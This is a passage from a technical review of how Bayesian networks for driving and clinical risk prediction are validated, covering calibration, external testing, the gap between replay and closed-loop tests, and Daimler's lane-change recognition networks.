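| Logarithmic score | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Cut-ins predicted (5,000 occur) | 5,000 | 4,017 |
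| Cut-ins for which the car holds its speed | 400 | 2,600 |
| Needless slowing or braking | 6,555 | 95 |

The error leaves the ranking unchanged and makes both scores only 3–4% worse, but the car now fails to respond to more than half of all cut-ins. With the earlier losses of 4 for a missed cut-in and 1 for a needless slowing, the total loss rises by 29%. A calibration check on vehicles that drift without signalling would detect the error, because the faulty network predicts a 16.8% chance that they will cut in, while 25.6% of them do. A sample of about 250 such vehicles, drawn from some 4,000 encounters, would show the difference roughly nine times out of ten.

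The logarithmic score is much better than the Brier score at detecting a small probability that is ten times too low. If a vehicle cuts in without either sign, the Brier penalty is 0.991 when the network gave this a probability of 0.45% and 0.999 when it gave 0.045%, while the logarithmic penalties are 5.4 and 7.7. But if the network gave zero probability to something that then happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, however good the other predictions were.

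A Brier score also needs a comparison, because even a constant forecast can score low when the event is rare. Assigning every vehicle a probability of 5% would score 0.0475. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over such a forecast, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The correct cut-in network scores 0.55.

### Testing on new patients and in new places

A network usually scores better on the cases it learned from than on new ones. Cross-validation estimates the difference without a second data set. In the ten-fold version, a program divides the cases into ten parts, learns the probabilities from nine, tests them on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. Related cases have to stay in the same part. If some of a driver's encounters are in the learning data and others in the test data, the network may score better because it has learned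 that driver's habits.

All ten parts still come from the same place and period, with the same equipment and the same way of recording outcomes. A test on later cases covers changes over time, and a test at another site also covers differences in people and practice. *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* shows how much performance can drop at another site, although its model is not a Bayesian network. The AUC was 0.73 in internal validation at the hospital that supplied the data but 0.65 at a second hospital, where calibration was also worse.

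Perkins, Yet and colleagues, in *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, ran all three kinds of test on a Bayesian network that estimates the risk that an injured patient's blood will fail to clot properly. The network uses 14 findings that doctors can collect in the first assessment. The researchers took its structure from the medical literature and learned its probabilities from 600 patients at the Royal London Hospital. They then tested the network on 491 new patients, some from a later period at the same hospital and the others from Oxford and Cologne.

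| Test | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, London | 0.93 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Later patients, London | 0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Oxford and Cologne | 0.93 | 0.85–1.0 |

The network ranked patients about as well in the new hospitals as in the old one, though the last interval is wide. Leaving out the blood-gas results, which were the strongest individual predictors, reduced the AUC for all new patients from 0.95 to 0.94. This small drop is encouraging for use outside a hospital, where such results may be missing.

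The outcomes treated as true depended partly on expert judgement. Laboratory results and a clustering algorithm agreed on the condition of about 90% of patients, and experts classified the remaining patients without seeing the network's structure.

Much the same group later compared a Bayesian network for this condition with the clinicians who would use it, in *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-one clinicians at two English air ambulance sites assessed 135 patients. The network's probabilities were better calibrated than the clinicians'. Its AUC was 0.87 and theirs was 0.83, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.33) because only 26 patients developed the condition. A high AUC may therefore be little better than experienced staff already achieve.

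### An expert-built network and 66 patients

Some networks have far fewer test cases. Clinical experts in Leipzig built a network for determining the stage of cancer of the larynx, with 303 nodes and 78,606 parameters. The hospital sees only about 80 patients with head and neck cancer a year, and its older records are mostly free text, so the developers had 66 coded cases to test it on. Kozniewski, Cypko and Druzdzel (2016), in *How Reliable Is a Measure of Model Reliability?*, used bootstrap resampling to find out how much such a test can establish:

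1. Draw 66 cases at random from the 66 records, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the ROC curve or calibration curve for this artificial sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. At each point along the horizontal axis, sort the resulting values and discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The remaining values form a 90% confidence band.

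For tumour stage T2, the calibration curve suggested that the network was underconfident, giving moderate probabilities where the observed frequencies were more extreme. Calibration looked better for stage T1a, but the band around the curve was so wide that Kozniewski and colleagues called for more data.

The researchers could not measure how the band would narrow with more patients, so they studied this using networks learned from a large set of forest-cover records. On those networks, the area of the band shrank quickly at first and levelled off at about 2,000 test cases. At 80 patients a year, the hospital would need 25 years to collect that many. The 2,000 figure is specific to the forest data, so a team should not treat it as a general rule. A better guide is that halving the width of a band takes about four times as many cases, because sampling error falls with the square root of the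 number of cases.

Bootstrapping also cannot produce a kind of patient that is missing from the sample. If none of the eight patients in a group has a given tumour stage, none of the resampled patients will have it either, and the confidence band at that point will have no width. Yet even if the true rate were 20%, a group of eight would have no patients with that stage about one time in six.

The developers of the larynx network also examined imprecise individual predictions and found four causes: errors in the patient data, missing data, relevant observations that were outweighed by others, and errors in the model. They then corrected both the data and the model. This kind of review finds faults that a summary score doesn't reveal, but once developers have changed a network to fit 66 patients, its score on those patients is no longer a reliable measure of how it will perform on others.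 Perkins and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing failed predictions during development and then testing the finished network on new patients.

### One cancer network at several hospitals

ENDORISK, a network for cancer of the lining of the womb, has had unusually thorough external testing. It estimates before surgery whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, which helps surgeons decide whether to remove the nodes. Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues built it from the records of 763 patients at ten European hospitals and tested it on 446 Norwegian patients (*Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model*, 2020). Two later studies tested it in Brno (Vinklerová, Ovesná and colleagues, *External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)*, 2022) and in Tübingen (Grube, Reijnen and colleagues,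 *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients*, 2022).

| Test | Patients | With metastases | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast | Predicted ÷ observed metastases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 446 | 52 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Brno | 226 | 41 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Tübingen | 247 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.01 |

The constant forecast gives every patient the average risk observed in that group. The network predicts better each time, but by less than readers might expect from the low Brier scores.

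The ranking was stable across the three groups, but the calibration was less stable. In Brno, the network predicted 31.2 metastases and surgeons found 41. The confidence interval for the ratio of predicted to observed metastases, 0.49 to 1.03, just includes 1, so chance could explain the shortfall. But the errors were concentrated among patients with advanced cancer, which suggests a real weakness in the network's predictions for that group.

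Tübingen is the clearest test of the network at a new hospital. Brno and a Norwegian hospital were among the ten that supplied the development data, although Vinklerová and colleagues excluded the 150 Brno patients already used. But in Tübingen, Grube and colleagues had to exclude 203 of 450 patients, largely because of missing data. The network's predictions of five-year survival, its other output, were much worse there, with an AUC of 0.698, so success with one node of a network does not validate the others.

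*ENDORISK-2*, an updated version published in December 2025, adds molecular tests and a preoperative assessment of how deeply the tumour has grown. Its AUC was 0.85 in Brno and 0.86 in Tübingen. None of these evaluations shows that patients do better when doctors use the network. A trial led by Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands began in October 2025 to test whether using ENDORISK improves risk assessment in daily practice.

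### A posterior probability is not a failure rate

A well-calibrated probability can still lead to a bad decision, and a system can act safely even when a probability is very uncertain. Hawkins and McDermid examined this problem in *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications*, using a simplified fire detector with illustrative numbers. The network estimates the probability of fire from four unreliable sensors, starting from a prior of 10%. The probability falls to 0.034% when no sensor reports a fire and rises to 11.8% when only the flame sensor does.

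They interpreted these figures as probabilities of failure on demand, the chance that a safety system fails when someone needs it. They reasoned that when the system indicates no fire, it will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 in the first case, which is probably acceptable, and about once in ten in the second, which is not. Only extreme probabilities would pass such a test, so they decided that this approach could not justify using a network in a critical role.

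This interpretation combines two different quantities. The posterior is the share of fires among all occasions with one particular pattern of evidence, while the failure rate on demand is the share of all fires that the system misses, whatever pattern they produce. By Bayes' rule, if the starting probability of fire is 10%, a posterior of 0.034% means that at most 0.31% of fires leave every sensor silent, which is nine times the posterior. If fires were 1,000 times rarer, the posterior for silent sensors would be far lower, but the detector would miss the same share of fires.

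The 11.8% figure is just as misleading. It implies that the flame sensor reports alone about 1.2 times as often in a fire as when there is none. If it reports alone on 2% of occasions without a fire, it does so in about 2.4% of fires, and ignoring those lone reports would add about 2.4 percentage points to the share of fires missed.

One decision rule can have several different error rates. In the cut-in network, a car that slows whenever the probability of a cut-in exceeds 20% misses a cut-in in 0.4% of encounters, which is 8% of all cut-ins, and slows needlessly in 6.6% of encounters. The 25.6% posterior probability of a cut-in given drift alone is different from all of these rates. Because it is above 20%, the car slows every time it observes drift alone and misses no cut-ins in those encounters.

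A safety target may use yet another unit, such as critical errors per second. Hawkins and McDermid mention a target for an automated taxi of less than one critical error in 100 million seconds, or about 28,000 hours. A car with ten encounters an hour would miss one cut-in every 25 hours on average. Most of these misses would not be critical, but the network's scores do not measure how many would be.

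The same confusion occurs with real patients. Reijnen and colleagues report a "false-negative rate" of 1.6% for ENDORISK, because 4 of the 249 patients with an estimated risk below 5% had metastases. But the Norwegian group had 52 patients with metastases, so the rule missed 7.7% of them. In the results of Grube and colleagues, the gap between the two measures grows as the threshold rises:

| Threshold for treating a patient as low-risk | Low-risk patients | Metastases among them | Share of low-risk patients with metastases | Share of the 20 metastases missed |
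|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 156 | 1 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 190 | 7 | 3.7% | 35% |
| 25% | 230 | 12 | 5.2% | 60% |

A patient who has just received a low-risk result needs the first percentage, and a hospital that wants to know what share of metastases its rule would miss needs the second. Calling the first a false-negative rate makes a rule that misses 60% of metastases appear to miss only 5%.

### Judging the decision rule

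Hawkins and McDermid proposed assessing the policy (the rule that turns evidence into actions) instead of requiring near-certainty from the network. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions over time when the true state is hidden. One possible action is to wait for more evidence.

The example is a well-known puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other door gains 10, and listening loses 1 but indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The best long-term policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97% likely to be there.

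The suggested scores for the fire detector are 10 points for putting out a fire, −100 for leaving one burning, −30 for an unnecessary release and −1 for waiting. If a correct all-clear scores 0 and the probability of fire is 11.8%, the expected values are −25.3 for releasing the suppressant, −11.8 for giving the all-clear and −1 for waiting. Waiting for another reading has the highest expected value, so an uncertain posterior need not lead to an unsafe choice.

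The weak point is the penalty for waiting, because it is the same whether or not a fire is growing. Hawkins and McDermid recognise that a main difficulty is choosing values that lead to safe policies. Their proposal also depends on accurate sensor probabilities, so those still need validating.

Medical researchers often judge a decision rule by its net benefit, which deducts false alarms from correct detections at a rate set by the threshold t:

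net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of cases

At a 20% threshold, four false alarms cancel one correct detection in the net benefit calculation. The cut-in network has a net benefit of 0.030, compared with 0 for never slowing and −0.19 for always slowing. The version with the 3% starting probability has a net benefit of 0.024. Reijnen and colleagues found that ENDORISK had a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one at thresholds from 5% to 55%.

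A network with a good AUC can do badly at the threshold its users choose. *Analysis of survival-related factors in patients with endometrial cancer* tested a different Bayesian network on 104 patients and found an AUC of 0.849. The network correctly identified all 24 patients who did not survive five years, but it also predicted death for 33 of the 80 survivors. Its predictions were right for 68% of patients, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 77%. Missing no deaths might be worth that many false alarms, but users can't judge that from the AUC.

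### What a recording leaves out

Recorded fires could fairly test the fire detector's policy until it releases the suppressant, because its decisions do not affect the sensors before then. After that, the recording does not show what the sensors would have read, because nobody was fighting the recorded fire. Recorded traffic stops being a fair test sooner, since other drivers may react as soon as the car slows.

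To avoid this problem, testers could keep only the encounters in which the human driver did what the model would have done. But these encounters would not be typical, because human drivers slow for their own reasons, such as the slow lorry in the earlier example.

Sometimes the action also determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Reijnen and colleagues tested the survival predictions on a group of 384 Dutch patients, but lymph node status was unknown for 308 of them. They therefore tested the metastasis predictions only on the Norwegian patients, who had all had lymph nodes removed. Similarly, when a human driver takes over from an automated car, the fleet log doesn't show what would otherwise have happened, so someone has to judge it.

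Developers commonly use replay to test networks that recognise manoeuvres, but how well it predicts the quality of driving is a separate question.

### Do good replay scores predict good driving?

The evidence comes mainly from neural-network planners, which choose a path for the car. A Bayesian network would have the same problem, because the reactions are missing from the recordings themselves. Driving researchers call replay "open-loop" testing. In the comparisons below, the closed-loop tests are run in simulation.

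Displacement error, an older replay score, is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A planner gets a worse score for passing a parked van a little later than the human did, even if both paths are safe. In a 2023 planning competition, the entry with the best replay score did poorly in closed-loop tests.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published replay scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes on which other vehicles react. It also examines NAVSIM, a newer replay benchmark that simulates four seconds of the planned path while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The NAVSIM score combines marks for progress, time to collision and comfort with penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road.

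The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the closed-loop driving score. A value of 1 means both tests rank the planners in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. A useful error measure would have a value close to −1, since lower error should go with better driving.

| Replay measure | Planners compared | Correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
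| NAVSIM total score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

The result for displacement error may be even weaker, because recalculating it from the paper's figures gives −0.14. The result for the NAVSIM total is much stronger, but it is based on eight planners, so its approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.55 to 0.98. The planners also differed in their sensors and training data.

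The weak correlation for collisions is the most worrying result for a safety-critical system. It is weak partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so there was little difference between them. Another reason is that a cautious planner can easily avoid recorded vehicles but get stuck when it has to interact with vehicles that react to it. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The closed-loop score therefore measures more than safety, so a low correlation with it does not prove that the replay measure fails to detect danger.

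*iPad* (2025) compares 20 versions of its own planner, saved at different stages of training, to avoid the differences between planners. Replay scores for progress again rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision measures were negatively correlated with it. The paper suggests this may be because the recorded vehicles could not react.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives a further reason why replay and closed-loop results can disagree. In replay, the planner faces only situations that the human driver got into. In a closed loop, it also has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices, so a small error can lead to situations for which the recordings contain no examples. The survey recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one with traffic that reacts to the planner. Wang and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo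 found in 2025 that replay errors predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, but that this relationship did not hold between families. Replay may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one network than for comparing different types of model.

Even a good replay score can lose its value once developers optimise for it. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths. One path in each pair went the wrong way, but the two were nearly identical in the other properties that NAVSIM's original score measures. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in score was only 0.00002, because direction had no weight in the original score. A later version penalises driving against traffic.

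Trained planners showed the same weakness. After developers trained one version of the ReCogDrive planner to maximise the score, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both. Zhu and colleagues also found that gains from optimisation could turn into losses in closed-loop tests when they changed how the simulator carried out the planned path. A team that has tuned a network's thresholds or utilities on a replay score therefore needs to test the behaviour it cares about separately, using a measure that was not part of the tuning.

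## Bayesian network driving models in simulation, on tracks and on public roads

In 2019, Díaz de León Torres and colleagues surveyed 13 applications of Bayesian networks to autonomous vehicles on land, at sea, in the air and in space. They concluded that all 13 "have been tested only on simulations" and called for tests in real situations. However, at least one such network had already run in a real vehicle by then.

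Two of the 13 cases contradict the claim. Bezemskij and colleagues tested a network for detecting attacks on a physical robotic vehicle, and Bazzano and colleagues trained one on data from people doing drone-traffic control tasks. Four other cases had less testing than a simulation would provide. Lane and colleagues worked through a numerical example about suspicious ships, two teams used hypothetical cases, and Thieme and Utne relied mainly on the literature and a sensitivity analysis.

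The remaining seven fit the description better, although at least one of them simulated only a single emergency. Coombes and colleagues simulated a light aircraft whose engine failed 400 metres above the ground, in an area with 14 mapped fields. Their network chose a long, grassy field without obstacles, far from any houses. The choice is sensible, but one emergency can only show that the network weighs the criteria roughly as its designers intended.

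The survey's omissions matter more than its wording. Only two of its 13 applications concern cars. One estimates the risk when a car loses satellite navigation, and the other divides the liability for a fault between companies. By 2015, at least two teams had run Bayesian networks in cars on public motorways, but the survey covers neither.

### Networks that help to choose a manoeuvre

The BATmobile project gave its networks the most authority. In *The BATmobile*, Forbes, Huang and colleagues (1995) used dynamic networks to handle noisy or failed sensors and uncertainty about both other drivers' behaviour and the effects of the car's own actions. The system then chose what an automated taxi should do. Both the taxi and the surrounding traffic were simulated. Forbes and colleagues described the project as unfinished and reported that the taxi coped with a range of difficult situations. The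 test was closed-loop, but the other vehicles followed programmed behaviour.

Schubert's lane-change network, which recommends a manoeuvre to the driver, was tested in conditions closer to real traffic. Ulbrich and Maurer report in *Situation Assessment in Tactical Lane Change Behavior Planning for Automated Vehicles* that Schubert picked sample sequences of motorway driving and traced how the expected utility of each lane change rose and fell. He also examined how uncertain measurements made a situation more ambiguous. An engineer can use such traces to judge whether the recommendations look reasonable, but a few chosen sequences cannot establish how often the recommendations are right.

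Ulbrich and Maurer put their own dynamic network into an Audi. It estimates whether a lane change is possible and whether it would be beneficial, separately for left and right, and another module makes the decision. To judge whether a change is possible, the software calculates how hard a faster car behind in the target lane would have to brake:

required braking = d² / (2 × (gap − d × 1 s − v × 0.8 s))

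Here d is the difference in speed, v is the Audi's speed, 1 second is the other driver's reaction time and 0.8 seconds is the time gap that driver wants to keep. If the part in brackets is zero or negative, the gap is too short. The Audi may start a lane change if the required braking is below 1 m/s², and it abandons one if the required braking rises above 3.5 m/s². The software also allows cautiously for measurement error.

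In one recorded scene, on a motorway near Ingolstadt with no speed limit, the Audi had slowed to 33 m/s behind a truck when a car came up in the left lane at 44 m/s. At those speeds, the formula requires a gap of about 98 metres to start a lane change and about 55 metres to continue one. The Audi detected the faster car 30 metres behind, let it pass and then pulled out.

The formula can only protect drivers whom the sensors have detected, and a very fast car might still be out of range when the Audi starts to move over. Ulbrich and Maurer therefore restricted lane changes to the left on roads without a speed limit, unless the Audi's sensors detected a slow vehicle in that lane that would hold up anyone behind it.

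The team tested the system in closed-loop simulation and then over about 60,000 km of public traffic, mostly on motorways. The Audi also drove 550 miles from Stanford to Las Vegas as a public demonstration. This is far more road exposure than any other network in this section has, but the team used the same 60,000 km to adjust the software and to test it. The paper describes individual scenes and does not report how often the network's assessments were wrong. Many of the relationships in the network were hand-coded rules and weights, so the drives are evidence that the whole system could work in traffic but do not show that the network's probabilities were calibrated.

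Noh and An's *Decision-Making Framework for Automated Driving in Highway Environments* describes a system that combines several measures of threat in Bayesian networks to rate the danger from each car and in each lane. A state machine, which is a set of fixed rules for moving from one manoeuvre to another, then decides whether to slow down, change lanes or overtake. Noh and An tested the system in staged scenarios on a closed high-speed track, then on public highways. They judged it reliable enough for automated highway driving, but they were assessing the sensors, networks and state machine together. The state machine could hide poor threat estimates by being cautious, or make poor use of good ones.

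*Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Driving at Road Intersections*, by Noh, describes software designed to handle drivers who break traffic rules. The software uses a digital map to predict where each vehicle could go, whether or not it is obeying the rules, and a Bayesian network to help assess the threat. Noh tested it in a vehicle on a closed urban road, where it had to react to real cars, some staged to follow the rules and others to violate them. But Noh chose the violations, so the result applies to drivers who break the rules in those ways.

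### Daimler's networks for recognising lane changes

Daimler's researchers gave their networks a narrower task and measured the results in much more detail. Weidl, Madsen and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness and Early Recognition of Traffic Maneuvers*, a 2016 conference paper, describe networks that recognise what two neighbouring vehicles are doing. The software runs the network once for each relevant pair, so the same network works in light and heavy traffic. It reasons in stages:

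1. For each measurement, such as distance from the lane marking, the network estimates the true value from the sensor reading and the sensor's current uncertainty.
2. It combines these values into hypotheses. One is that the vehicle is moving sideways towards the marking, another concerns its path, and a third is that there is free space to move into.
3. From the hypotheses, it estimates whether each vehicle will cross the marking on its left or right.
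4. It combines the results for both vehicles with their relative position to identify the manoeuvre, such as another vehicle cutting in ahead.

The software reports a manoeuvre when its probability exceeds 65%. The researchers chose this threshold using sequences outside the final test. Domain experts set the original probabilities by hand, using formulas in which a lane change becomes more likely as a vehicle nears the lane marking and moves sideways faster.

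The test set had 336 sequences from ordinary motorway traffic, recorded with radar and a stereo camera. A vehicle changed lanes in 236 of them, and none did in the other 100. Weidl and colleagues compared five versions of the network. Two used the original hypotheses, and three added a possible motive for changing lanes: the vehicle was closing on a slower one and had a safe gap beside it. All except the first used extra evidence about the road and nearby vehicles, such as a solid lane marking.

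In the table, recall is the share of lane changes that the network recognised, and precision is the share of its lane-change reports that were correct. Lead is the average time from recognition until the middle of the vehicle's front bumper crossed the lane marking.

| Network | Missed lane changes | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 11 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 1.07 s |
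| Original with extra evidence | 5 | 7 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 1.11 s |
| Static, with motive and path | 6 | 16 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 1.18 s |
| Static, with motive, without path | 14 | 13 | 94.5% | 94.1% | 1.11 s |
| Dynamic, with motive, without path | 10 | 19 | 92.2% | 95.8% | 1.11 s |

The extra evidence removed four false alarms without adding any misses. One of its rules is that a driver with no vehicle ahead has no reason to change lanes. That is usually true, but a driver may also move over to reach an exit, and the sensors may have missed a vehicle ahead. In either case, the rule could suppress a correct warning, although it did not make the original network miss any lane changes in the test.

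Compared with the original network with extra evidence, the static network with motive and path recognised lane changes 0.07 seconds earlier on average, but it raised nine more false alarms and missed one more lane change. The motive is an imperfect sign of a lane change, because a driver who catches up with a slower car often overtakes but sometimes just brakes.

The dynamic network did worse than the original one on both kinds of error, but it also lacked the hypothesis about the vehicle's path, so this result does not show that modelling time was a mistake. The static network that used the same hypotheses is a fairer comparison. The dynamic network found four more lane changes than that network and raised six more false alarms.

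The sample also limits what the comparison can show. In the same sequences, the dynamic network missed ten lane changes and the original missed five. Even if those five were all among the ten, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. The dynamic network raised 19 false alarms and the original with extra evidence raised 7, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

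### What 236 lane changes can establish

Cut-ins by other vehicles matter most to a following car, but they made up only 29 of the 236 lane changes, so the overall recall mostly reflects other lane changes. The original network recognised 25 of the cut-ins (86%), and the dynamic network recognised 23 (79%). Four of the original network's five misses were cut-ins. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on cut-ins runs from about 4% to 32%.

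The test car itself made 124 of the lane changes, more than half of the sample, and the original network recognised all of them. An assistance system may need to infer its driver's next manoeuvre, but an automated car plans its own lane changes and doesn't need to infer them. For the 112 lane changes by other vehicles, recall was 95.5% with the original network and 92.0% with the dynamic network.

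Weidl and colleagues write that automotive safety requires accuracy close to 100% at a prediction horizon of one second. Their test was too small to demonstrate this, even with a perfect score. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in 236 lane changes is (1 − m)^236. This falls to 5% when m is 1.26%, so a perfect score would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 1.3% on the miss rate. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 lane changes without a miss. For cut-ins alone, the upper bound would be nearly 10% even if the network recognised all 29.

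The precision figures are distorted in the same way as the results of the staged track runs described earlier, because 70% of the test sequences contained a lane change, far more than in ordinary driving. Suppose the seven false alarms of the original network with extra evidence all came from the 100 lane-keeping sequences, a false-alarm rate of 7%. On a road where only 5% of such sequences contain a lane change, the network would correctly report about 49 lane changes in 1,000 sequences and raise about 67 false alarms, so its precision would be 42% instead of 97.1%. A count of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving would be more useful for deciding whether the network may brake a car.

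The researchers also cleaned the data before the test, which included visually checking the quality of every sequence. This is reasonable for comparing networks, because bad recordings would obscure the differences between them. But a car on the road cannot discard bad sensor data, so accuracy on clean sequences probably overstates the accuracy to expect in daily use.

The average lead of 1.1 seconds is the time between recognition and the moment the middle of the bumper crosses the marking, when half of the vehicle's front is already in the new lane. If a vehicle 1.8 metres wide moves sideways at 0.9 metres per second, its side touches the marking one second before that moment, so a lead of 1.1 seconds gives only about a tenth of a second's warning before the vehicle touches the line. Some leads were much longer, from 1.5 to 6.72 seconds in 36 sequences. In the best case, the dynamic network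 recognised a cut-in 5.88 seconds earlier than the original network, because the other driver was closing on a slower vehicle.

### From the 2016 results to a 1.12% error rate

Two years later, in 2018, Weidl, Madsen and colleagues reported much better results for the dynamic network in *Early and accurate recognition of highway traffic maneuvers considering real world application*. It recognized maneuvers about 1.1 seconds ahead, with an error rate of 1.12%. They found it more accurate and more stable than the static models.

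The researchers had changed both the network and the test. *Optimization and Machine Learning in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Wang, 2017) describes how they replaced hand-set probabilities with ones learned from motorway recordings. An expectation-maximisation algorithm learned how strongly a vehicle's position and sideways speed indicate a lane change, and a counting method learned how these values change from one time step to the next. Wang learned separate probability tables for the test car and other vehicles, because the measurements of other vehicles were noisier. He also learned separate tables for movements to the left and right. In his recordings, vehicles moving left were usually speeding up to overtake, so the tables would need new data before anyone used them in a country where drivers overtake on the right.

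The new test set had 350 sequences, half of them lane changes. Weidl (2018), in *Surrounding-aware, Early and Accurate Recognition of Maneuvers in Real Highway Traffic*, gives these results:

| Network | Lane changes recognised | Lane-keeping recognised | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 98.3% | 0.77 s |
| Original with optimised parameters | 98% | 100% | 1.05 s |
| Dynamic, with logistic regression | 98.9% | 100% | 1.13 s |
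| Static, with linear and logistic regression | 99.4% | 96.2% | 1.40 s |
| Dynamic naive Bayes, learned only from data | 99.4% | 55.2% | 2.13 s |

The dynamic network's 98.9% is probably the same result as the 1.12% error rate. With about 175 lane changes, that rate corresponds to two misses, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to about 4%. The sample is far too small to justify reporting the error rate to two decimal places.

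The dynamic network's drop from ten misses to two is also not evidence of improvement by itself, because the sequences were different. The new set does not seem to have been easier, since the original network recognised 97.9% of lane changes in 2016 and 96.1% in 2018. That makes a real improvement more plausible, but most of it came from better probabilities. Optimising the original network's parameters raised its recall by about two percentage points and its lead by 0.28 seconds. The dynamic network added about one more point (one or two lane changes) and 0.08 seconds.

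The naive Bayes network in the last row recognised nearly every lane change more than two seconds ahead, but it also reported a lane change in almost half of the sequences without one. Neither recall nor lead is therefore enough by itself to judge a network.

Some of the gain in lead time came from a calculation outside the network. Wang fitted a logistic curve to the network's recent output probabilities and extended it by ten time steps, or about 600 milliseconds. Suppose the probability of a lane change is 40% and its log-odds have been rising by 0.2 per step. The curve reaches 83% ten steps later, so the software reports a lane change now, although the network's posterior is still well below the 65% threshold. If the rise was only sensor noise, the report is a false alarm. Wang found that extrapolation magnified small disturbances in this way, so he smoothed the output with a moving average,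 which lost some of the time gained. A calibration check of such a system has to include the extrapolated probability, because the software compares that figure with the threshold.

### Running the network on a car's processor

Daimler needed the network to be fast and use little memory, as well as be accurate. Weidl, Madsen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Optimizing Bayesian Networks for Recognition of Driving Maneuvers* that a car's control unit works in 20-millisecond cycles, which several applications share. Manoeuvre recognition could use 0.15 milliseconds of each cycle and 250 kilobytes of working memory. For one pair of vehicles, the original network took up to 3 milliseconds and 5.9 megabytes on a computer much more powerful than the control unit.

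The researchers halved the number of states of some variables and replaced large tables for sensor noise with normal distributions. They also split the network into fragments, using the posterior of each fragment as evidence for the next. Changes like these reduced the longest running time to 1.42 milliseconds. Each change can also alter the network's answers, so the 2016 team reran the original network on all its test sequences and confirmed that splitting it had not reduced its accuracy.

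In the 2016 tests, the split networks took 1.05 to 4.06 milliseconds on average. The dynamic network was the slowest, at 27 times the target. Wang reports 0.149 milliseconds for a dynamic network a year later, just under the target, and the 2018 article also reports 0.15 milliseconds. These results show that the target is achievable, but running times depend on the hardware, so some control units may not meet it. For a safety function, the longest running time matters more than the average, because a correct warning that arrives after the end of the cycle may be too late to use.

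Ulbrich and Maurer evaluated their network about 30,000 times a second, or once every 0.03 milliseconds. They used a laptop-class processor, and their network consisted largely of simple rules, so comparing this speed with the other method's does not show which method is faster.

### Driver models and run-time monitors

Other networks supply information that a planner needs rather than planning or recognising a complete manoeuvre. For example, they predict what another driver will do or warn that the vehicle's equipment is failing. Their probabilities come from very different sources.

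In *Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior*, Oza built driver models for the BATmobile using simulator data. He first generated data from networks with known probabilities and checked that the learning program could recover them. This is a good verification test because a failure would have pointed to the program. He then learned three networks from vehicles in the BATmobile simulator, but a hand-written decision tree controlled those vehicles. If the car in front was dangerously close, the tree made them brake hard and steer away, and otherwise it might move them into a faster lane. A network that predicts these vehicles well has learned the tree's rules, which may or may not resemble those of human drivers. Oza's project could also extract speeds and positions from videotapes of traffic, which would be a better source for modelling human drivers.

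Later models combine road and simulated data. Meyer-Delius, Sturm and Burgard, in *Regression-Based Online Situation Recognition for Vehicular Traffic Scenarios*, used laser measurements from a car in real traffic and from a simulation. Their dynamic network learned how each type of traffic situation typically develops, and could recognise a situation before it was complete. *Dynamic Bayesian networks for driver-intention recognition based on the traffic situation* describes a model that infers a driver's intention from the surrounding traffic, without observing the driver. It covers a real motorway, a simulated rural road and a simulated roundabout. Good results on the motorway may not carry over to the roundabout, where drivers have to give way and slow for different reasons. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) also predicts drivers' intentions, using a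 filtering method.

Run-time monitors check a vehicle while it operates. The attack detector of Bezemskij and colleagues is one of the few with data from a physical robot. A simple classifier first detects abnormal behaviour. A Bayesian network then uses 17 measurements, including battery voltage, compass bearing and the rate of messages on the vehicle's internal network, to classify the cause as a cyber attack, a physical attack or neither. The researchers trained the Bayesian network on 70 data sets and tested it on 30. Even if it classified all 30 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 10%. A robot on a routine mission can also behave abnormally in far fewer ways than a car in traffic.

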